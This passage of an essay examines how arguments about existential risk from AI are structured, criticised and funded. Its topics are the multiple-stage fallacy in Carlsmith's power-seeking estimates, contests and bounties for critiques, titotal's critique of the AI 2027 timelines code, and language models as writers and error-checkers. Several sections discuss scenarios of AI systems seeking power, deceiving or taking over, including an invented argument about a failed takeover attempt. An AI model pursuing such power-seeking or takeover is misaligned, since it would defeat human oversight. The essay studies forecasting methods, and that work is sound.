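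The first complaint can make a large difference. Suppose we are 75% likely to be in a world where each of the six premises has a 95% chance of being true, and 25% likely to be in one where each has only a 35% chance. Considered alone, each premise then has an 80% chance. But if the first premise turns out true, we are more likely to be in the first kind of world, so the second premise has an 88% chance. Once five have turned out true, the sixth has a 95% chance. The probability that all six are true is 55%, more than twice the 26% we would get by multiplying six 80% chances together.

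Carlsmith and Kaufman both used conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman admitted that a subtler problem remained, because people find it hard to imagine that several surprising things have happened and to revise their whole picture of the world as much as they would if those things really had. Someone who doubts premise 3 of Carlsmith's list because they expect AI to improve gradually should reconsider that expectation before estimating the conditional probability of premise 5, and many people won't.

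An earlier premise can also make a later one less likely. If a team keeps discovering safety problems only after they occur, and then fixing them, its record gives little reason to expect that it will prevent the next one. Multiplying the premises' separate probabilities would then overestimate the chance of safety. An author therefore can't correct for the fallacy just by raising the final number.

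Kaufman defended the method by pointing out that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the chances of each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can check how many visitors completed each step last month, and nobody has such a record for the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith defends the method by arguing that a claim may depend on many things going right or wrong whether or not anybody lists them. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum thread about his report, he wrote that leaving a claim whole can hide this, and that he didn't see giving up on breaking claims down as a solution.

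He also tested his estimate by rewriting the argument in other forms. A version with three premises has probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to the original. He thought this did little to remove bias, since he was by then used to thinking in six premises. Another version negates the same six premises to give the chances that things will go well, so humanity survives if any one of the original six is false.

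Soares objected to this feature. He thought survival needs several things to go right together, so a list of requirements for survival would be more natural than one for doom. With six requirements for survival at 80% each, the chance of surviving is 26% and the chance of doom is 74%. Giving middling figures therefore raises the estimated chance of doom in a list of requirements for survival, but lowers it in a list of requirements for doom.

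Authors who offer several routes to a conclusion can make the reverse mistake, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Ten independent routes to catastrophe at 10% each give a 65% chance of at least one. If the correct figure is 2% each, the chance is 18%. A reader might accept either figure for a single route without much thought, since both mean "unlikely".

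One forum commenter tried to show that six-stage estimates are unreliable by putting the chances of not underestimating each successive stage at 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50%. Multiplying these gives an 8% chance of getting the whole estimate right. This calculation is itself a six-stage estimate with middling probabilities. The commenter also didn't allow for the possibility that someone who judges the first stage well will judge the others well too.

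An easy precaution is to write down a direct guess for the conclusion before giving figures for the premises. If that guess differs a lot from the product of the premises' figures, either some premise's figure is wrong or the author believes in a route to the conclusion that isn't on the list. The superforecasters' median figures for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. That can happen because the product of medians needn't equal the median of the products. They also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, which together make 2.4%. The last question covers 130 more years, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the longer list of premises pushed their answers down, but it is a reason to ask them whether it did.

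### Stated cruxes

Authors who state their cruxes can keep critics from attacking points the authors would happily give up, and can shorten the exchange. Van Nostrand suggests a test for whether a point is evidence or only an example. If its author would answer a refutation with "okay fine, but there are a million other cases", it was an example. If Yudkowsky and Soares had labelled their book's comparison with evolution as evidence or as an example, Barnett and colleagues would have known whether to attack it.

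Liron Shapira, who hosts debates on AI doom and puts its probability at roughly 50%, prepares cruxes for his opponents. For one live debate he listed 11 claims that contradict the case for doom, including that AGI isn't coming soon and that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence. He called the list the Doom Train, and anyone who doesn't believe in doom has to get off by accepting at least one claim. His opponent disagreed with some of what he said, but in *My p(doom) is 17.42%: here's why* praised the effort to make the debate more structured and legible.

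Such a list can mislead if readers are asked for only one stop. A sceptic could give each of the 11 claims only a 15% chance of being true, assuming each time that the earlier ones are false. They would accept none of the claims, yet be 83% confident that at least one is true, and so put the probability of doom at 17%. Asking for a probability at each stop would show this, but it would also turn the list of cruxes into a list of premises, with all the difficulties of multiplying their probabilities.

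People can also reassess cruxes quickly as events unfold. The DeepMind researchers used their votes to identify seven questions that seemed to explain their disagreements, such as whether capabilities would increase smoothly and whether AI systems would become useful for safety research before they became good at deception. After reviewing the following year's developments, the survey's organiser was somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation, and usefulness for safety research seemed so far to be ahead of deception. Updating a verdict on all 43 points would have taken longer.

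The best cruxes include a date by which they should be settled. The 2026 reviewer of Yudkowsky's list was frustrated by his point that nobody knows what is going on inside AI systems, because he didn't say what level of understanding would prove it wrong. A commenter found one in a question Yudkowsky had set up in September 2022 on Manifold, a site where people bet on predictions. The question was whether researchers would, by the end of 2026, find any useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky had bet the probability down to 25%. The commenter warned that the answer could also be no because the patterns inside language models are all simple, so people may still disagree about what the result means.

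### Argument maps and maintained versions

An argument map is a diagram of which claims support which others and which objections apply to each claim. It can leave readers with less to reconstruct than a list does, because it can show that two routes depend on the same premise. A critic who refutes that premise can then see everything that depends on it. But somebody has to draw the map, and a line between two claims doesn't show how strong the support is. Large maps are also hard to read, and one person got lost in Temple's material on debate trees.

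Arbital was the most ambitious attempt to host such structured arguments among people worried about AI. Yudkowsky and the programmer Alexei Andreev started the site in the mid-2010s. Readers could assign probabilities to individual claims, and authors could link each explanation to its prerequisites. The site attracted few writers, and development stopped in 2017. LessWrong imported Arbital's pages in 2025, and people still cite the one on the multiple-stage fallacy. Pages that explained one idea well remained useful without the surrounding claims and votes.

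AI Impacts took a simpler approach in 2024, when it put ten arguments for existential risk from AI on its wiki, with short counterarguments, and invited readers to vote on them. Readers can quickly see how many different arguments there are, and a critic can answer one in an afternoon. But refuting an argument may not change anyone's view, because the compilers don't necessarily hold it and people who do may prefer another wording.

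Maintaining one canonical version of an argument keeps critics from answering the wrong text. Carlsmith's report comes close to this. He left the 2021 figures in place and added dated notes about the change to them. The forum post that collects the reviews lists three later edits, in October 2022, July 2023 and October 2023, each adding new reviews, so readers can find the critics' responses on one page.

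Other people can also link their work to a stable list of premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table matching its claims to Carlsmith's premises, with a warning that the two sets are closely related but not identical. Without that warning, a reader might count evidence for one version of a premise as evidence for another.

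An author who maintains a version of an argument has to keep working on it for years. Revising the text without a record can also confuse later readers. In the comments on the 2026 regrading, someone objected to a sentence that described Yudkowsky as surrounded by people whose predictions had been fairly precise, saying it was basically just Christiano. The author reworded the sentence, and the objector called the new one an improvement. Later readers will find an objection to wording that is no longer there. Keeping old versions available solves this, provided the author also says which one they now stand behind.

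### A short argument rewritten

The following argument is invented, but it resembles one that some sceptics make.

*People worry that AI will take over before anyone can stop it, but we will get plenty of warning. Early systems will be clumsy and give themselves away. Companies record everything their systems do, and a story like that can't stay secret for long. After such a scare, no government could stand by. There will be time to fix the problem.*

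A critic would have to guess what counts as giving oneself away, who has to find out, and what governments would do. The author could write the same argument like this, where each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

1. Before any AI system is able to take power from people and keep it, a weaker system will openly try and fail: 80%.
2. The company running it will notice, and will recognise that the attempt was deliberate: 75%.
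3. Officials with the power to act will learn of it within six months: 80%.
4. Their governments will impose limits strong enough to stop the next attempt, and will do so before a more capable system makes it: 40%.

*Conclusion: a failed attempt will lead governments to prevent an AI takeover (19%).*

*Crux: premise 4. I would raise it to 70% if the countries with the leading AI companies had already given a regulator the power to halt a training run, and lower it to 20% if a serious attempt became public and a year passed without new limits.*

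The author's own figures make this kind of rescue unlikely, although the prose sounded confident. This is partly because two of the reassuring sentences left out a step. A company can record everything without noticing what it has recorded, and a government can refuse to stand by and still act too late. Raising the probability of premise 4 to 70% would bring the probability of the conclusion to 34%.

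The 19% doesn't imply an 81% chance of a takeover, since AI systems might never seek power, or safety researchers might solve the problem without any scare. If the author had initially put the chance of a good outcome at 90%, most of that confidence must come from reasons like these, which belong in a separate list. The author should also ask whether 40% is the right figure once the first three premises have come true, because officials who have just learned of a deliberate attempt may be much more willing to act than they seem today.

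The new version took perhaps an hour to write and is a little longer than the old one. In an afternoon, a critic can now look up how quickly governments acted after past industrial disasters and publish a few hundred words on premise 4.

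## Paying for criticism and using language models to produce it

A critic can write a few hundred words on one premise in an afternoon, but a thorough answer to a long argument takes weeks, and most people who could write one have better-paid work. A sponsor can make up some of the lost income, as Mowshowitz's sponsors did when they paid him to reply to Yudkowsky's list. Language models may also help by doing some of the reading and writing. Either may give readers more criticism, but someone still has to check whether it is right.

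### What the sponsor pays for

A sponsor who commissions a review pays for it whatever the reviewer concludes, as Open Philanthropy did for the reviews of Carlsmith's report. Even if the reviewer finds no flaw, the sponsor learns that a qualified person looked. A prize goes only to the best entries, so most entrants are not paid. A bounty is a fixed payment for anything that meets a stated standard, such as a confirmed error.

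| Scheme | Paid for | Largest payment | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund worldview prize, 2022 | moving the fund's probabilities | $1.5 million | the fund, with superforecasters as a check |
| Open Philanthropy's contest, 2023 | changing or clarifying the judges' views | $50,000 | an anonymous panel of its employees |
| *AI 2027* bounties, 2025 | errors, changed minds, alternative scenarios | $2,500 | the scenario's authors |

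A large prize can pay little per entrant. Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 and received 135 entries, an average of $1,667 per entry. That is $39 to $119 an hour for a bounded rebuttal that takes 14 to 43 hours, and $6 to $23 an hour for a full answer that takes 72 to 280 hours. In fact, 129 of the 135 entries won nothing.

### The Future Fund's prize

The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 it announced prizes for work that changed its assumptions about AI, because it thought outsiders had examined those assumptions too little. It also wanted to test a common explanation for the lack of rebuttals, that experts could easily point out the errors in speculation about AI but don't bother to.

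The fund estimated a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if somebody develops AGI by 2070. It offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved this estimate to 7% or 35%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. It also offered similar prizes for changing its estimate of when AGI would be developed, and $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard critique of its position.

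A critic could have aimed at a single premise. Nick Beckstead, whose own probabilities the fund was using, found Carlsmith's estimates pretty reasonable and said he would probably change his mind if someone showed that the figures for the premises should be much higher or lower. If his 15% had come from multiplying a list like Carlsmith's, showing that one premise was just under half as likely as he thought would have lowered it to about 7%. But Beckstead also said that none of the existing reviews of Carlsmith's report would have won a large prize. One of them was by Soares, who put the risk above 77%, so at least one review had argued for a big enough change without persuading him.

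The fund did not plan to read every entry, and relied partly on researchers it trusted to point out those worth reading. It said it would not explain why it had ignored the others, so an entrant who heard nothing could not tell whether the fund had rejected the argument or never seen it.

In November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote, in a personal capacity, that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. One person had already spent a couple of weeks researching an entry and had planned to spend five more, which shows that critics who work for a prize risk losing it if the sponsor fails. The experiment ended without showing whether a large reward would bring out the experts' objections.

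### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy adopted the idea with much smaller prizes. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised to accept work published since 23 September, so people who had started writing for the Future Fund could still enter that work. Open Philanthropy (2023) asked for essays on either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of catastrophe if AGI came by 2070. The judges gave two-thirds of the weight to how much an essay changed their beliefs and one-third to how much it clarified the concepts.

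The contest had no word limit, but the organisers warned that they would find it harder to engage with pieces over 5,000 words. Reading 135 entries of that length at average speed would take a judge about 47 hours. Sponsors also have limited attention, so a critic who needs 12,000 words to answer a long argument is at a disadvantage in a contest.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners. Pope won one of the two first prizes for an essay on the comparison with evolution, the subject he had most wanted Yudkowsky to answer. The other went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that investors did not expect transformative AI within thirty years, because interest rates would be much higher if they did. They concluded that either markets were badly wrong or such AI was not coming soon.

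The contest doesn't seem to have changed the judges' minds much. When asked how far Open Philanthropy had moved, Schukraft said that its staff held diverse views and that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He added that the judges were looking for the best challenges to their own position, so it wasn't surprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk. The choice of winners therefore isn't evidence that sceptics have the better arguments.

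Schukraft said that the judges found some of the winners' arguments much more compelling than others, but the announcement did not identify them. Mowshowitz complained that almost nobody would know what to do with all this effort. He had published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay at the time and still stood by it almost word for word. He had not thought to enter the rebuttal, and regretted this once the essay won. Barnett, who later criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, thought the essay was useful because it tested an apparently obvious claim, but he doubted that interest rates would necessarily rise if investors came to expect transformative AI. Another reader thought the word "refuted" was too strong, since the views of people with a lot of money at stake were at least some evidence.

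The contest paid $50,000 for an argument and nothing for replies to it. Its publicity may have drawn some replies anyway, but not all of them gave reasons. One commenter called one winning essay methodologically doomed and two others very weak evidence, then apologised for not explaining why, saying that "explaining details is not worth it". He was worried that people would defer to Open Philanthropy's choices. Most of these objections appeared only in comments, so someone who reads only the winning essays won't see them.

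Open Philanthropy gave its largest single award, $75,000, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated existential risks and tried to persuade one another. The work wasn't written for the contest. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

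### *AI 2027* and its bounties

In April 2025 a small nonprofit published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. Several appendices give supporting forecasts, and one came with code.

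According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the nonprofit offered critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds enough that they would have written the story substantially differently, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also invited people who disagreed with a forecast to bet against it. The payments are small for a thorough critique. A critic who changed the authors' minds after fifty hours of work could earn as little as $5 an hour.

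Hundreds of people reviewed the text before publication, though some saw only parts of it. They included Carlsmith, Ngo, Mowshowitz and at least one well-known sceptic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Several mistakes in the forecasting appendix still got through, so the number of reviewers was a poor guide to how closely anybody had checked the code.

### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who writes as titotal was at first happy to ignore the AI 2027 scenario and wait for its predictions to fail. But it kept spreading, and a video about it got millions of views, so titotal read the code, which was only about 300 lines long. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* appeared in June 2025. titotal did the work in spare time and limited it to one appendix, but still apologised that the critique had become almost as long as the write-up it criticised.

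The appendix forecast when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of its best programmers much faster and more cheaply. One method extended the trend in AI time horizons measured by the research group METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. The forecast started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In the version that titotal objected to most, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

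The flaw in this curve takes only school mathematics to see. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65. After *n* doublings the elapsed time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months,

which never exceeds 45. The horizon therefore doubles about ten times in the first 30 months and 21 times in the first 40, then becomes infinite at 45. For any later date, the formula gives meaningless numbers. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the expression at all, so an AI that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day.

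Peter Johnson, a critic on Reddit, had already tried something similar. When he set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The AI Futures Project included his objection, which he summed up as starting from "a sloth with an abacus", in a round-up of reactions (*AI 2027*). It admitted that it had put the curve together quickly, but said that the trend was meant only for recent systems.

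titotal also ran the model backwards. It assumed that AI tools already made research about 10% faster and that this gain would grow. Continued into the past, the same formula implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated in the write-up that AI tools had sped up progress by 3% to 30%. The mismatch came from a mistake in how the code filled in the speedup between two dates.

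Other objections were that the code didn't match its description. The write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, to estimate when AI systems would reach the best human level. The program didn't use that estimate, because the forecasters had entered their own dates by hand. titotal first called this a falsehood, then found a table that gave the dates and apologised for the word, but still thought the write-up was misleading. titotal also objected that the forecasters had shared a graph as their prediction when neither version of the model had produced it.

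titotal's last point about the curve would be harder to settle. METR's data had only 11 points, and titotal fitted two different curves to them about equally well. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months.

The post *The practical value of flawed models* describes its writer's quick look at the same code. The writer distrusted the fast-growing curve and set its probability to about zero, but missed most of what titotal found. Publishing the code made it easy to start checking, though how much people found depended on how long they kept looking.

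### The authors' reply and revisions

Lifland checked a draft of the critique for factual errors, and he and Kokotajlo soon replied to it in a comment. They said they would pay titotal $500 and fix several mistakes, but did not expect the criticisms to change their overall median significantly. Lifland later added a note that a significant change now seemed plausible.

Some months later they published a fuller answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They reported that they had paid Johnson $500 as well, and had rerun the program with the fixes both critics had prompted and a few of their own. With Lifland's parameters, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Correcting the speedup bug alone accounted for nine months of that 27-month delay.

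They rejected the main objection. Lifland had given a 45% probability to the horizon growing faster than exponentially, and after more thought he believed it should have been higher. He argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite horizon, so the curve has to bend upwards. He also argued that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks takes less new skill than going from one minute to two. titotal had doubted both ideas. Neither side could test these ideas by rerunning the program, because they concern systems that nobody has built.

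The published code and numbers gave the critics something definite to check, which most prose arguments don't. Johnson changed one number, and anybody could repeat what he did. When the authors accepted a correction, they could say how many months' difference it made. By comparison, Barnett needed thirteen footnotes to establish what MIRI had meant by a few sentences, and his critics still disagreed.

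Publishing a model doesn't show whether the conclusion depends on it. In the discussion of titotal's post, one defender said the forecast was a check that the authors' views didn't contradict reasonable assumptions, and had never been the basis for those views. Another reader answered that the authors had in effect chosen the settings to match their intuitions, and that this was a different kind of evidence from extending a trend. The authors preferred their second forecasting method, which titotal also criticised. None of them had 2027 as a median date, since the story was meant to show a plausible year.

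The details of the story are even harder to refute. The AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) includes a remark that the authors gave one guess about an AI's goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, because any single guess is unlikely to be right. A critic who showed that this guess was wrong would only confirm what the authors already thought likely.

The AI Futures Project announced a new timelines model on its blog on 31 December 2025 and clarified in January 2026 how its forecasts had changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace held throughout, the 23 months from publication to the story's superhuman coder would become 26 to 33. The project and its critics could make this comparison because the scenario included dates and numbers.

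### Who judges

The people who judged titotal's critique had written the forecasts it criticised. They paid for mistakes that anyone could confirm by running the program and turned down objections that took judgement to assess. A fair outsider might have made the same decisions, but so would a biased author, so we can't tell from the decisions alone whether the judges were biased. In an outside assessment, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz was grateful for the substance of titotal's work, but objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title and thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

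A judge's starting opinion also affects which arguments can win. The Future Fund expected critics to doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit that it was a mistake, so it arranged for superforecasters to look for good entries it had missed. But the superforecasters who later answered questions about Carlsmith's premises put the chance of catastrophe at 6% if AGI arrived by 2070, which is below the fund's 7% threshold. An essay arguing that the risk is low could change a 6% estimate much less than a pessimistic essay could.

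The same difficulty arose within Open Philanthropy's panel. Its members' risk estimates ranged from about 5% to about 50%. An essay that persuaded every judge to halve their estimate would lower the highest by about 25 percentage points and the lowest by about 2.5. Since the rules rewarded changes in belief, its chances of winning would depend on which judges read it. The organisers kept the panel anonymous so that entrants wouldn't write for one person's opinions, but they also said that Open Philanthropy's published work broadly represented the panel's views. An assumption the whole panel shared would be as hard for them to question as for any other group of like-minded critics.

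A sponsor can reduce these biases by letting critics choose half of the judges, or by asking judges to record their probabilities before and after reading an entry. *AI 2027* did something similar with its bets. The two parties to a bet on whether a superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028 named an outsider to judge it. For another bet, the possible judges were Mowshowitz, two other people, and the three best AI systems at the time.

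### Machine-written arguments

People still rarely let an AI system judge a bet, but they already use such systems to write. In March 2025 LessWrong's moderators, seeing more and more submissions that looked machine-written, adopted a policy asking people not to post text that a language model had produced with little or no editing. Authors could use a model as an assistant if they added significant value, checked the information, and vouched for everything in the result. The moderators suggested a rough minimum of one minute's work per 50 words.

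By that standard, an author needs at least 200 minutes for a 10,000-word essay, while pasting in a model's first draft might take ten. The time requirement is modest, since it is about a fifth of average reading speed, and a moderator can't check it. The requirement to vouch matters more, because someone who has promised to stand behind every claim can't answer an objection by saying that the model wrote that part.

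### How well models find errors

Checking is harder to automate than writing. In May 2025 Guijin Son and other researchers published SPOT, a benchmark of 83 scientific papers containing 91 known errors, each of which had led to a correction or retraction. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Over eight runs on the same material, models rarely found the same error again.

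Later that year Federico Bianchi and other researchers built a checker on GPT-5 and ran it on papers from leading AI conferences and journals. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as those in formulas, calculations and tables. Human experts examined 316 of the problems it reported and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Most were fairly minor.

These results are closer than they look. The first study counted only errors already on record, so it excluded any new mistakes a model found. The newer model was also stronger. Both figures are probably out of date, since current models are stronger again, but they are still useful for estimating the cost of checking a machine's output.

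If 6.1% of a checker's reports identify real errors, a person has to examine about 16 reports to find one, which takes eight hours at half an hour each. At 83.2%, it takes 36 minutes. But if only one confirmed error in ten affected a premise the argument depends on, a critic using the better checker would examine about 12 reports for each refutation. That would take six hours, still far less than the 72 hours or more that a full answer might take.

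Long informal arguments are a harder case than either study, because experts who would agree that a sum in a table is wrong may disagree for years about whether evolution is a good comparison for training an AI. There is no list of confirmed errors in essays about AI risk, so it is hard to measure how many a model misses. A model would do best on the parts that resemble a scientific paper. It could probably have run the *AI 2027* program backwards, or noticed that 45 months was a limit, in a few minutes. It would have had more trouble judging the weight that Lifland gave to that curve.

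### Vouching for a machine's objections

A reader can prompt a model to look for flaws in any essay, however obscure, but that alone doesn't raise the essay's exposure much. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, and there is only a 5% chance that someone will confirm the objection and publish it where the reader would see it. Exposure is then 0.01, less than the 0.015 for a single human critic who is unlikely to engage. If the chance of confirmation and publication were 50%, exposure would be 0.1, and credence in an unrefuted argument would rise from 30% to 32.3%. If the model also had a 60% chance of finding the flaw, credence would rise to 38%.

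Unconfirmed objections can even make things worse. A model asked for objections will nearly always supply some, whether or not the argument is sound. If 95% of flawed arguments and 90% of sound ones had a machine-written critique attached, learning that an argument had one would lower a reader's confidence that it was sound only from 30% to 28.9%. Readers would soon ignore such critiques, including the few that were right.

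To vouch for an objection, a person has to read the relevant passage, confirm that the error is real and that the conclusion depends on it, and be willing to answer replies. Their endorsement counts for more if they had reason to hope the objection was wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo in effect vouched for titotal's criticism when they paid for bugs in their own code, because readers who couldn't follow the program could see that its authors accepted the bugs were real.

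*Rescuing Counterspeech* describes a way to do this on a larger scale. The Community Notes program on the social network X lets users write notes that correct misleading posts, and promotes a note when people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. The paper argues that approval from only one camp is a poor sign of a note's quality, because the note may please people who never believed the post, or fail to challenge those who did. The program seems to be weaker at stopping false posts early, perhaps because it needs too many votes. A note on an essay with a few hundred readers might never collect enough votes, but one person from each side could judge it instead.

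### Whose costs have fallen more

The table compares the estimated work of writing a bounded rebuttal to a 10,000-word text with and without a language model. The first column repeats the earlier guesses, and the second assumes that the critic uses a model and checks its output.

| Step | Hours without a model | Hours with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Learning the background | 2–8 | 1–4 |
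| Restating and confirming | 3–8 | 1–3 |
| Checking one premise | 2–8 | 2–8 |
| Writing the reply | 4–10 | 1–4 |
| Answering defenders | 2–6 | 2–6 |
| Total | 14–43 | 8–28 |

A language model saves the critic the most time on writing the reply and restating the argument. It also speeds up learning the background, because a critic told to read the Sequences can ask a model which of the 333 essays bears on the objection and then read that one. The critic should still read the essay, because defenders may disown a model's summary. This estimate assumes that a model saves no time on checking the premise, which is probably too cautious for factual claims and about right for analogies. Overall, the critic saves between a third and a little under half of the time.

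Language models save the author more time than the critic. At the pace Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, 10,000 words would take 15 to 31 hours. An author who uses a model and spends only LessWrong's suggested minimum needs three hours and twenty minutes, a saving of at least 78%. Without models, the critic needed between half and three times as long as the author. When both use models, the critic needs 2.4 to 8.4 times as long, which is close to Brandolini's ratio at the upper end. If the author pastes in a draft that took ten minutes, the critic needs 48 to 168 times as long.

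That last ratio applies only if somebody feels obliged to answer the draft. A forum that requires authors to vouch for their text can reject the draft. A critic can also reasonably ask the author to name the premises its conclusion depends on before reading further, which an author who hasn't read the draft will find difficult.
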